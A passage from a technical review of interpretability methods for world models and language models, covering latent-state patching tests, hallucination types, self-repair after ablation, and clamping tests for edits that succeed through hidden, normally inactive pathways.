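The patch for a new case therefore doesn't use that case's native counterfactual, but it does use the simulator's exact positions and velocities, which an experimenter may not have in other settings.

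A rollout passed if it stayed within limits on five measures: the error in the changed velocity, the error in derived quantities such as the distance between the discs, the error over the 12 predicted steps, changes to anything the edit should have left alone, and violations of the simulator's physics. At least 80% of a model's rollouts had to pass in each of two groups of cases, or strata. In the first, neither the altered nor the unaltered future contained a collision. In the second, the unaltered future contained a collision, and the edit changed what followed.

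Liu and Chen tested ranks 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 32 on three models. Rank 4 was the smallest at which at least two models passed both strata. It was also the smallest when they replaced the regression's prediction with the correct coordinates. They then fixed the procedure and applied it to three newly trained models, with these shares of passing rollouts:

| New model | No collision | Collision |
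|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% |

Two of the three models passed in both strata, which met the standard Liu and Chen had set in advance. Random patches of the same length failed in all three models. The patch fitted for the eighth frame also met the standard at the sixth, seventh, ninth and tenth frames.

A rank of 4 is about what we would expect if each of the four velocity components that a request can change had its own direction. Liu and Chen stress that this rank doesn't mean the latent state is four-dimensional.

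They next requested changes to both velocity components of one disc, without refitting the patch. The patch passed in 90.1% of cases in models trained only on single-component changes, and in 98.0% of cases in models also trained on two-component changes.

The more successful patches were typically farther from the reference patch, which is the native counterfactual's difference projected onto the same four directions. On a scale from 0 (identical patches) to 2, the typical distance was 0.770 in the models with the 98.0% pass rate and 0.631 in the others. Measuring closeness to a reference therefore can't replace running the rollout. But this compares two groups of three models, and within one model a closer patch may still tend to work better.

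### A test that every patch passed

Liu and Chen also tried to edit position. They shifted one coordinate of one disc by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20, left the velocities alone, and ran the simulator from the shifted position to get the correct future. The rollouts met the criterion in all three models at every size with the intended patch, with a random patch of the same length, and with no patch, so their success gave no evidence about the edit. The intended patch failed the check that it was specific to the right disc in every model and at every size.

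The tolerance probably explains this. In the velocity test, the limit on the 12-step error was 0.287 for cases without a collision. The error is a root-mean-square over eight coordinates, each divided by its typical spread. If a disc is 0.20 out of place and nothing else is wrong, it stays 0.20 out of place until it hits something. With the smallest of the position scales, 0.559, the error is

(0.20 / 0.559) / √8 ≈ 0.13

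If the position test used similar limits, an unpatched rollout would pass easily even at the largest shift.

A velocity error is easier to detect because it makes the position error grow. A disc whose velocity is wrong by 0.264 is 0.79 out of place after 12 steps of 0.25 time units. The same calculation gives a 12-step error of 0.34 to 0.40, which is over the limit. But for the middle change of 0.132, the error is only 0.17 to 0.20. The other four limits are also loose enough for an unpatched rollout to pass in most cases.

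So even the velocity test was lenient for small changes. If the three sizes were equally common and the model otherwise perfect, about two thirds of unpatched rollouts without collisions would pass. The 80% requirement excludes them. The third new model's 71.1% is barely above the two-thirds estimate, so the pass rate in that model and stratum is little evidence that the patch worked. G would avoid this problem because it measures the improvement over not patching.

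### What an edit has to beat

A passing rollout has several possible explanations besides a correct edit, and each calls for its own control:

- The criterion may be too lenient. With no patch, the rollout should fail.
- Any disturbance of that size might have the same effect. A random patch of equal length should fail.
- The edit may change motion in general instead of one disc's motion. When the experimenter requests the same change for the wrong object, the rollout should fail to match the future intended for the right one.
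- The effect may not depend on when the edit happens. The same change at the wrong time should fail to match the intended future.

Liu and Chen used all four controls in the velocity test, and they behaved as required. They also ran the editing procedure with a requested change of zero. This can still produce a patch, because the regression includes a constant and the discs' current state.

A control is useful only if its correct future clearly differs from the intended one. For example, if the largest velocity change comes one step late and nothing collides, the disc ends up only 0.066 out of place, which is far too small for the limits above to detect. A wrong-time control therefore needs a longer delay or a collision in between, and the experimenter can check in the simulator that the two futures differ by more than the tolerance.

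Random patches can be too weak a control. In this model, the observation at the moment of the edit affects only 32 of the 192 coordinates, 16 for each disc, because the network computes the rest before the observation arrives. The native differences and any patch built from them lie entirely in those 32 coordinates. A random patch drawn from all 192 would put about 83% of its squared length in coordinates that the intended patch never touches. A stricter control is a wrong patch built from the same four directions. Chen and Liu used one in their September 2026 follow-up, along with a patch of the opposite sign and a request for the wrong disc.

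### Where the patch goes after it enters

Chen and Liu followed the difference dₖ between the patched and unedited latents for 12 steps. They first measured how much of its squared length stayed in the four directions through which it had entered:

‖UUᵀdₖ‖² / ‖dₖ‖²

Here U contains those four directions. For comparison, they calculated where the model's dynamics would carry the directions. If Jₖ is the Jacobian at step k, multiplying the Jacobians along the unedited rollout gives the moved directions:

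Uₖ = Jₖ₋₁ ⋯ J₁J₀U

They then measured the share of dₖ that lay in the space spanned by Uₖ. The table gives the range across three models.

| Share of the squared difference | After 1 step | After 12 steps |
|---|---|---|
| In the original directions | 0.8–13.7% | 1.4–10.6% |
| In the directions predicted from the Jacobians | 86.9–97.4% | 87.8–98.3% |

A random vector would have about 2.1% of its squared length in any four directions, so in some cases almost nothing recognisable remained in the original four directions after one step. The architecture makes this shift likely because the patch enters through the 32 coordinates that the observation affects, and the next update spreads it to the other 160.

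Measuring persistence along the original direction is misleading because the model's dynamics can turn an edit's effect into other directions. Suppose an edit makes a pendulum swing slightly faster, and the model describes the pendulum by its angle and speed, scaled so that a swing traces a circle. If a quarter of a swing takes 12 steps, the difference made by the edit turns by 7.5 degrees per step. After four steps, 75% of the squared difference is along the speed direction, after eight steps 25% is, and after 12 steps none is. By then the full effect is in the angle, as it should be, and a measurement along the speed direction would miss it. Comparing the edited rollout with the native one at each step would show no loss.

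A difference can lie in the right directions and still produce the wrong future, so Chen and Liu also tested how the moved difference affects the rollout. At each of the first ten steps, they took the unedited state, added the difference that the Jacobians predicted from the original patch, and let the model continue. They scored the result by how much of the patch's improvement it kept, with 0 for the unedited future and 1 for a future as good as the patched one. Across nine models and both strata, the 18 median scores ranged from 0.744 to 1.034, and 17 were above 0.85. Two of the 18 cases failed the stricter requirements, which included beating the wrong patches. A tenth model had failed the initial check of its native rollouts, so they didn't test it further.

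The pattern also held in an LSTM, another type of recurrent network, with six directions instead of four. The predicted directions captured 93.6 to 99.7% of the difference, and the scores ranged from 0.894 to 0.986. This test was easier to pass because each patch came from the case's own native counterfactual instead of from a regression.

In a final test, Chen and Liu checked whether the patched state would respond to further changes as the native counterfactual does. For each state, they found the directions in which a small change would most affect the next eight steps. In all three models, the patched state's directions overlapped more with the native counterfactual's than the unedited state's did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap rose by 0.082 to 0.098 in two models, but by only 0.004 to 0.006 in the third.

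These results come from one small world with deterministic physics, no actions and direct access to positions and velocities. They show that one edit can make the rollout follow the intended future when the model already predicts that future well, a condition many world models don't meet.

### Three ways a model can hallucinate

A hallucination is a rollout that looks plausible but departs from what the environment would do. Hansen and Wang distinguish three types and give a test for each. Their model has 350 million parameters and is based on the design of Dreamer 4.

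Perceptual hallucination occurs before the rollout starts, when the encoder and decoder turn an unfamiliar scene into a familiar one, as in the earlier maze with the wrong walls. Reconstructing a real frame and comparing it with the original tests for this. Hansen and Wang measured reconstruction accuracy in decibels, where a gain of 10 means a tenth of the squared error. Reconstructions scored 38.3 on ten training tasks and 17.3 on ten tasks the model had never seen, so the squared error was more than a hundred times as large on the unseen tasks.

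In action-marginalised hallucination, the model predicts a plausible future that barely depends on the agent's action. To test for this, Hansen and Wang shuffled the actions among the examples in a batch and measured how much the prediction error rose. They counted the actions as ignored if the error rose by less than 10%. On the ten unseen tasks, the error rose by only 12%.

A scene-diverging hallucination is a physically impossible event during the rollout, such as a Pong ball teleporting back into play after a point. The test counts a rollout as divergent if it is no more accurate than a video that repeats the last real frame. This test is broader than the definition, because small errors can also accumulate until the repeated frame is the better prediction.

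Each type affects the three-way comparison differently. A perceptual hallucination makes the native future wrong from the start, because the encoder misrepresents the altered scene, so the experimenter should decode the native counterfactual before running it. If the model ignores actions, an edit that should change the effect of a joystick move will seem to do nothing. A rollout that diverges late can make a good edit look bad, unless the native rollout diverges in the same way.

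Hansen and Wang argue that all three types come mainly from gaps in the training data. To test this, they collected 50 episodes from each of the ten unseen tasks and trained the model further, repeating the process with several sources of data. The second column of the table compares the rollout with a frozen frame, and the last column gives the score of a planner that used the model.

| Further training on the unseen tasks | Rollout accuracy compared with a frozen frame | Planning score (0 to 1) |
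|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 dB | 0.276 |
| Episodes without any action | +0.7 dB | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 dB | 0.228 |
| Expert play | +2.8 dB | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 dB | 0.362 |

Even training on episodes with random actions took rollouts from much worse than a frozen frame to better than one. When Hansen and Wang retrained only the dynamics on those episodes and left the encoder and decoder unchanged, rollouts stayed 11.3 dB worse than a frozen frame, so most of the failure on the unseen tasks was perceptual. Training on episodes without actions improved the predicted images but lowered the planning score from 0.276 to 0.163, though each score averages only three episodes per task.

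This is good evidence that missing data causes hallucinations and that adding data reduces them. It is weaker evidence that data matters more than architecture, because Hansen and Wang didn't vary the size or design of the model.

### When imagined effects are worse than none

An experimenter can also check a world model by changing the agent's actions in both the environment and the model, without editing the latent state. If the model gets the effect wrong, the error can't come from an edit. Vakalis's Intervention Gap tests on the running robot Cheetah used this method with 96 groups of trials, each with three starting states and six pairs of contrasting pushes to the joints.

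Vakalis required two checks on real frames before applying a linear probe to the latents that the model predicted. First, a probe had to read the robot's current speed from the latents of real frames. Then the same kind of probe had to detect the real effects of the pushes in the latents of later real frames. Without these checks, a poor result might have meant only that the probe was bad.

The table gives the probe's R² and also includes Finger Spin, a task in which a simulated finger spins a hinged object. For effects, an R² of 0 means the probe does no better than predicting that the pushes make no difference.

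| Model and task | Current state, from real frames | Effects, from real frames | Effects, from predicted latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, Cheetah (3 versions) | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| PreJEPA, Cheetah (5 versions) | Passed | About 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| LeWorldModel, Finger Spin (3 versions) | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

In all 11 models, the probe was less accurate on predicted latents than on real ones. In some, the failure was severe: the imagined effects were worse than predicting no effect. This happened in all three LeWorldModel versions on Cheetah, one of three on Finger Spin, and none of the PreJEPA versions, so it is not a general property of latent world models, or even of LeWorldModel.

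A short calculation shows how R² can fall so low. If the predicted effects are g times as large as the real ones and have a cosine similarity of c with them, then

R² = 2gc − g²

With c = 0 and the earlier range of 1.7 to 2.6 for g, this gives values from −2.9 to −6.8, close to the range measured for LeWorldModel on Cheetah.

The Cheetah result relies on a poor probe, which explained only 13 to 20% of the variance in the effects on LeWorldModel even on real frames. The probe may also be inaccurate on predicted latents that differ slightly from encoded ones. The failed version on Finger Spin is stronger evidence in one respect, because there the probe explained over 70% of the variance on real frames.

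A model can fail this test and still predict well on average. Suppose one push raises the robot's speed from 10 to 10.1 and another lowers it to 9.9. If the model swaps the two outcomes, each prediction is wrong by only 2%, but the predicted effect has the wrong sign. Vakalis found a similar contrast. In a separate test of predicting the robot's motion, LeWorldModel's error was 0.38, less than half the 0.84 of TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a latent world model trained partly on rewards. Yet LeWorldModel was the one that failed badly on the effects of pushes. A three-way comparison should therefore also check the difference between the edited and unedited futures.

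Accurate reward predictions aren't enough either. Vakalis compared five sizes of TD-MPC2 on Cheetah and found that the agent's return fell as errors in predicted motion grew, with a rank correlation of −0.90. The error in predicted reward stayed small for all five. The largest model had one of the best reward predictions, the worst motion predictions and a very low return. The comparison covers only five related models on one task, so the pattern may not hold generally.

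When the checks on the probe fail, no verdict is justified. They failed when Vakalis tested the effects of pushes in three newly trained TD-MPC2 models. In a separate study of DreamerV3, a probe could reliably read the current state from the encoder's unnormalised class scores, but not from the sampled z, from h, or from both together. Vakalis therefore drew no conclusion about how well DreamerV3 predicts the effects of actions.

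## Whether the edited state is processed by the model's normal computation

An edit can pass every earlier check and still work through a computation the model never uses in unedited games. In that case, the rollout matches the intended future and the paddle moves down, but the experimenter draws the wrong conclusion about why the paddle moves in those games.

A network with two units is enough to show this. Suppose an actor reads two latent coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and moves the paddle down when A + B is greater than 1:

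- A = max(0, x₁)
- B = max(0, 2x₂ − 2x₁ − 2)

In ordinary play, both coordinates are 0 when the ball is high and 2 when it is low. B is therefore always 0, so the paddle depends on x₁ alone. An experimenter takes a state with a high ball and patches in one coordinate from a state with a low ball.

| State | (x₁, x₂) | A | B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, high ball | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
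| Natural, low ball | (2, 2) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| High ball with x₁ patched | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| High ball with x₂ patched | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Both patches move the paddle down with exactly the natural score, and the two patched states are equally far from the natural ones. But the x₁ patch works through A, as in ordinary play, while the x₂ patch works only through B, a hidden pathway. An experimenter who tried only the x₂ patch would conclude that x₂ steers the paddle, although x₂ has no effect in ordinary play.

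### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a departure from natural states harmless if it doesn't affect later computation. In the simplest case, the next layer multiplies the state h by a matrix W, and the edit adds a change δ with Wδ = 0. Then W(h + δ) = Wh, so the layer's output stays the same. More generally, a change v is harmless to a function ψ on a set of states if ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every state x in the set. The x₁ patch meets this definition because the patched state differs from the natural low-ball state by (0, −2), and adding (0, −2) to either natural state leaves the score unchanged.

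Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or causes a dormant change, which has no visible effect in one context but alters behaviour in another. Suppose the agent also presses the fire button when B + c is greater than 3, where c depends on the rest of the game and never exceeds 2.5. In ordinary play B is 0, so the agent never fires. After the x₂ patch B is 2, so the agent fires whenever c is above 1. An experimenter who tested the patch only in games where c stays at or below 1 would miss this change. Grant and colleagues point out that ruling out such changes would mean testing every context, which is infeasible.

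The same edit can work through the model's normal computation when applied to one state and through normally inactive units when applied to another. In a three-unit example by Grant and colleagues, adding the same mean-difference vector to two natural states changes the predicted class of both. The whole score comes from a normally active unit in one case, and from a unit that is inactive in every natural state in the other. Checking a method on one edit is therefore not enough to trust all of its edits.

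Whether a departure is harmful also depends on the claim. The x₂ patch is good evidence that changing x₂ can steer the paddle, but it misleadingly suggests that x₂ steers it in ordinary play. A change with Wδ = 0 doesn't undermine a claim about the layer's output, but it can mislead someone who studies the individual products of weights and activations, because those change even though their sum doesn't.

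### The dispute over dormant directions

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how patching along one direction can activate a dormant pathway. The direction is the sum of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. The value along the disconnected direction differs between the donor and recipient runs, but nothing downstream depends on it. The dormant direction can affect the output, but the value along it is the same in both runs. Patching along either direction alone doesn't change the output. Patching along their sum can, because the difference in the disconnected part is used to push the state along the dormant part.

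Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x to its output:

- Hidden state: (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)
- Output: 2h₂ + h₃

Here h₁ is disconnected, h₂ is dormant and h₃ carries the number. Suppose the recipient has x = 1 and the donor has x = 5. Patching along an equal mixture of h₁ and h₂ gives the state (3, 2, 1) and the output 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same output as patching h₃. The natural states form the line (x, 0, x). The problem can't be detected by distance from this line, because the misleading patch ends closer to it (2.4) than the faithful patch of h₃ does (2.8).

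Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the task of naming the right person. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the two names in the hidden activations of a feed-forward layer. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching the layer's entire activation increased the preference by 8%.

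They got very different results in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. There, the learned direction reduced the preference by 140.7%, usually reversing it. The reduction was 127.5% after they removed the part of the direction that the main downstream heads don't read, and 123.6% when they patched the entire activation.

Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions to be common in feed-forward layers that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. They found such directions even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. They therefore recommend patching at bottlenecks like the residual stream, which later computation can't bypass.

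Wu, Geiger and colleagues object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that the test also rejects good directions. Makelov and colleagues themselves treat h₃ in the copying network as faithful. But removing the part of h₃ that the output weights cancel leaves only 20% of its effect, so the output reaches 1.8 instead of 5. A large drop in effect therefore doesn't prove that a direction is misleading.

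Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the feed-forward patch changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share the signal, so a component that shifts the preference by almost half is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. In a separate experiment on factual knowledge, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so Wu and colleagues reasonably suspect overfitting.

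The two groups agree on the algebra but disagree about whether to call the effect an illusion or a discovery about the network, and about how strong the evidence is that it occurs in real models. The name matters little for a claim about ordinary behaviour, because a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs can't explain that behaviour. But Wu and colleagues' counterexample shows that researchers need a better test.

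### When later layers compensate

Ablation can also make an important part look unimportant, because later layers may compensate for its loss, which is known as self-repair. McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer of their 7-billion-parameter language model, a later attention layer often contributed more to the predicted word. They call this the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top prediction's score, also lowered it less.

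In the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost score, so a layer that directly contributed 10 points would appear to contribute only 3. Compensation was strongest at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit to the layer's direct contribution explained 92% of the variance in compensation. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches units off, so training had not prepared it for missing parts.

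In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the three main attention heads that copy the correct name in GPT-2 small. This lowered the model's preference for that name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating all 11 heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Gong and colleagues find backups by ablating each remaining head twice, once with the main heads working and once without them, and ranking the heads by how much the effect of ablating them grows. This ranked a true backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model.

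If backups are dormant until an ablation, then the ablation itself activates a hidden pathway. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue instead, in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, that some components always work against others. On their account, ablating a component also removes the opposition to it, which looks like repair.

They tested this on true-or-false questions in four language models by gradually moving one or two important neurons from their normal value to the value for the opposite answer. Of the 81 downstream directions they measured, 68 responded in proportion to the change, whereas a backup that switches on would do nothing at first and then respond. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights. On GPT-2's name task, three of the ten testable heads didn't respond proportionally, so this pattern may not explain every backup.

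Normalisation can also cause self-repair. Many networks divide an activation by its overall size, so if an ablation shrinks that size from 10 to 8, whatever remains is scaled up by 25%. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) confirmed this for a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, where nothing else could have compensated. Normalisation usually explains only part of the repair. In GPT-2 XL with ten heads ablated, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) traced 0.51 of the 0.97 points of repair to the responses of later components.

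*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) found that self-repair also occurs in an image model, where it depended on what the ablated block computed and not just on the size of the disturbance. In a recurrent world model, both later layers and later time steps could compensate for an ablation. If ablating the encoded height of the ball barely affects the paddle, the experimenter should check for compensation before concluding that height doesn't matter.

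### Planting pathways to test the tests

In an ordinary network, nobody knows for certain which edits succeed by the normal route. Beiming Liu and Minjie Chen, who are not the Liu and Chen of the two-disc experiments, solved this problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways themselves. Each planted unit computes

a = max(0, u·x − b)

Here x is the input to a feed-forward layer after the edit, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly above the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore inactive on all these prompts, but an edit can activate it.

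The study covered 1,405,500 edits on four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. In one task the model chose a singular or plural verb, and in the other it chose "he" or "she" after a phrase like "The king from Paris said that". Each edit was then repeated with the planted pathways switched off. An edit that produced the intended answer only when those pathways were on had succeeded by the wrong mechanism.

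Liu and Chen scored methods for detecting these cases by AUROC, which here is the probability that a random wrong-mechanism success looks more suspicious than a random genuine one. On the gender task, nearest-neighbour distance and the local-PCA residual had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than guessing. They suggest this may be because a small push can be enough to trigger a hidden pathway, while the normal route often needs a larger change. When failed edits were included, the distances did better (0.53 to 0.84) at finding edits that got most of their effect from a planted pathway, but an experimenter mostly needs to judge the successful edits.

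### The clamping test

Beiming Liu and Minjie Chen's own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, examines the computation after the edit:

1. Run the model on ordinary prompts. For each feed-forward neuron after the edited layer, record the range of its activations, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. Keep separate ranges for each answer.
2. Make the edit and record the answer and its margin M, the difference between the scores of the two possible answers.
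3. Repeat the edit, but force every later neuron to stay within its range for that answer. Work layer by layer, so that each layer receives inputs from layers already clamped.
4. Record the new margin, M_clamped, and calculate

HPC = max(0, sign(M) × (M − M_clamped)) / typical natural margin

Suppose a typical natural margin is 4. If the edit gives a margin of 3 and clamping reduces it to −1, HPC is (3 − (−1))/4 = 1, and the answer flips. If clamping leaves the margin at 3, HPC is 0, and the decision did not depend on any neuron leaving its range. In the two-unit network, clamping B to its natural value of 0 would remove all of the x₂ patch's effect and none of the x₁ patch's.

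The table gives the range of average AUROCs across the four models and both tasks. In the middle column, the planted pathway used new silent units or drove existing neurons outside their natural ranges. In the last column, it acted through 128 neurons that each stayed within its natural range, so only their combination was unnatural.

| Detection method | Single units leave their range | Only the combination is unnatural |
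|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Projection, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Clamping works well when single units leave their range, partly because of how the test was designed. For the new silent units, clamping does nearly the same thing as switching the pathway off, which is how Liu and Chen labelled the edits. They treat these results as a sanity check and unnatural combinations as the real test, where clamping had AUROCs of only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

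Projection helps in some of these cases. Before clamping, it moves each layer's activation onto a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest natural activations with the same answer. This raised AUROC to 0.73–0.85 in both Pythia models and on the verb task in Qwen2.5-7B. On the gender task, AUROC reached only 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2, so detecting unnatural combinations remains unsolved.

### How common hidden pathways are

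Planted pathways can't show how often hidden pathways arise naturally, so Liu and Chen also ran the test on unmodified models. They counted a success as suspicious if its HPC was above 1, meaning that clamping removed more than a typical natural margin. With standard methods, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none were in Qwen2.5-7B.

They then ran a restricted search, which trained an edit that could not use the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal. When they excluded only the widest direction and the one an ordinary search had found, none of the 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B was suspicious. But on the verb task in Qwen, 49 of 154 successes (32%) were suspicious, and excluding the four widest directions gave a similar rate, 30%.

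The Pythia results favour Wu and colleagues, since the restricted search seems to have found more of the genuine signal rather than a hidden pathway. The Qwen results suggest that hidden pathways can occur without anyone planting them, but the ones found are only candidates because nobody knows the correct labels for an unmodified model. The neurons involved were also normally active ones pushed beyond their range, not dormant ones.

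The low rates may also be underestimates, because the threshold can miss edits that succeed through the wrong mechanism. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of these edits when single units left their range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of units was unnatural. Liu and Chen also edited the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer problems, so the results don't show how common misleading directions are inside feed-forward layers.

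### Optimised edits and plain donor patches

An edit trained only to produce the intended output will use whichever pathway works best. Beiming Liu and Minjie Chen ran distributed alignment search on models with planted pathways that pushed single units out of range. On the gender task, most of the margin came from those pathways in 81–100% of successful edits. On the verb task, that share ranged from 0.2% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen.

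In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share of successes on the gender task that relied on planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty didn't solve this problem in the restricted search, where at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied on planted pathways.

A plain donor patch isn't trained, so it can't be optimised to use a hidden pathway, though it may activate one by accident. In the unmodified models, none of the successful patches that copied the donor's whole activation was suspicious. Experimenters should therefore run a plain patch at the same place as any optimised edit. If only the optimised edit works, as in the feed-forward layer that Makelov and colleagues studied, it needs closer examination. This comparison can also cast doubt on a sound edit, because the plain patch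 may fail when it carries two genuine signals that cancel.

A hidden pathway could also explain LoReFT's success on DreamerV3 in Cartpole, where it beat the reference patch even when no change was requested.

### A proposed test for recurrent world models

The clamping test could be adapted to an agent like Dreamer. The following version is a proposal, not an established method.

1. Run many unedited rollouts from reserved episodes. At each step, record the range of every unit in the transition network (which updates h and predicts z), the actor and the value head (the critic). Keep separate ranges for each action the agent chooses.
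2. Run an unedited and an edited rollout with the same random noise. At the step of interest, record the actor's preference, m = ln π(down) − ln π(up).
3. Repeat the edited rollout with every unit clamped to its range for that step and for the action chosen in the edited rollout.
4. Calculate how much of the changed preference remains:

R = (m_clamped − m_unedited) / (m_edited − m_unedited)

Suppose m is −2 without the edit and 2 with it. If clamping gives 1, then R is 0.75, and most of the change remains when units are kept within their natural ranges. If clamping gives −1.5, then R is 0.125, and the choice depended mainly on units outside their ranges. Clamping one network at a time would show which networks contain those units. In Dreamer, the value head doesn't affect the actor's choice during a rollout, so clamping it matters only for claims about predicted value. In an agent that plans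 with value estimates, clamping the value head could also affect the action.

Clamping can distort the result because it also changes ordinary states. If each range leaves out 0.1% of natural values at each end, a network with 1,000 units will have about two outside their ranges even in an unedited state. Over 15 steps, that makes about 30 small corrections, which the recurrent network can amplify. The experimenter should therefore clamp unedited rollouts too and measure how much their actions change. A small change can also flip a sampled class in z, so the test should use several sets of random noise.

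Clamping is itself an edit, so it may create an unnatural combination or set off self-repair. It can also remove a legitimate response to a new situation. If someone moves the coin in CoinRun, some units may leave their usual ranges even when the agent sees the altered level through its ordinary encoder. If clamping a rollout from the native counterfactual gives an equally low R, the new situation is probably responsible rather than the edit.

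The test may miss more hidden pathways in recurrent networks than in language models. Many recurrent networks keep each unit's value between −1 and 1, and if natural values already fill that interval, an edit can't push a unit outside it. The edited state can then be unnatural only in its combination of values across units, which is the case that clamping handles worst. Projecting the edited state onto nearby natural states first might help, but it could also erase a legitimate edit.

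An experimenter could test how serious these problems are by planting pathways in the actor. One kind would be a unit that is inactive throughout ordinary play. The experimenter would find edits that succeed only through this unit and check whether R is lower for them than for edits that work without it. A second kind, spread across units that stay within their ranges, would show how much the test misses.
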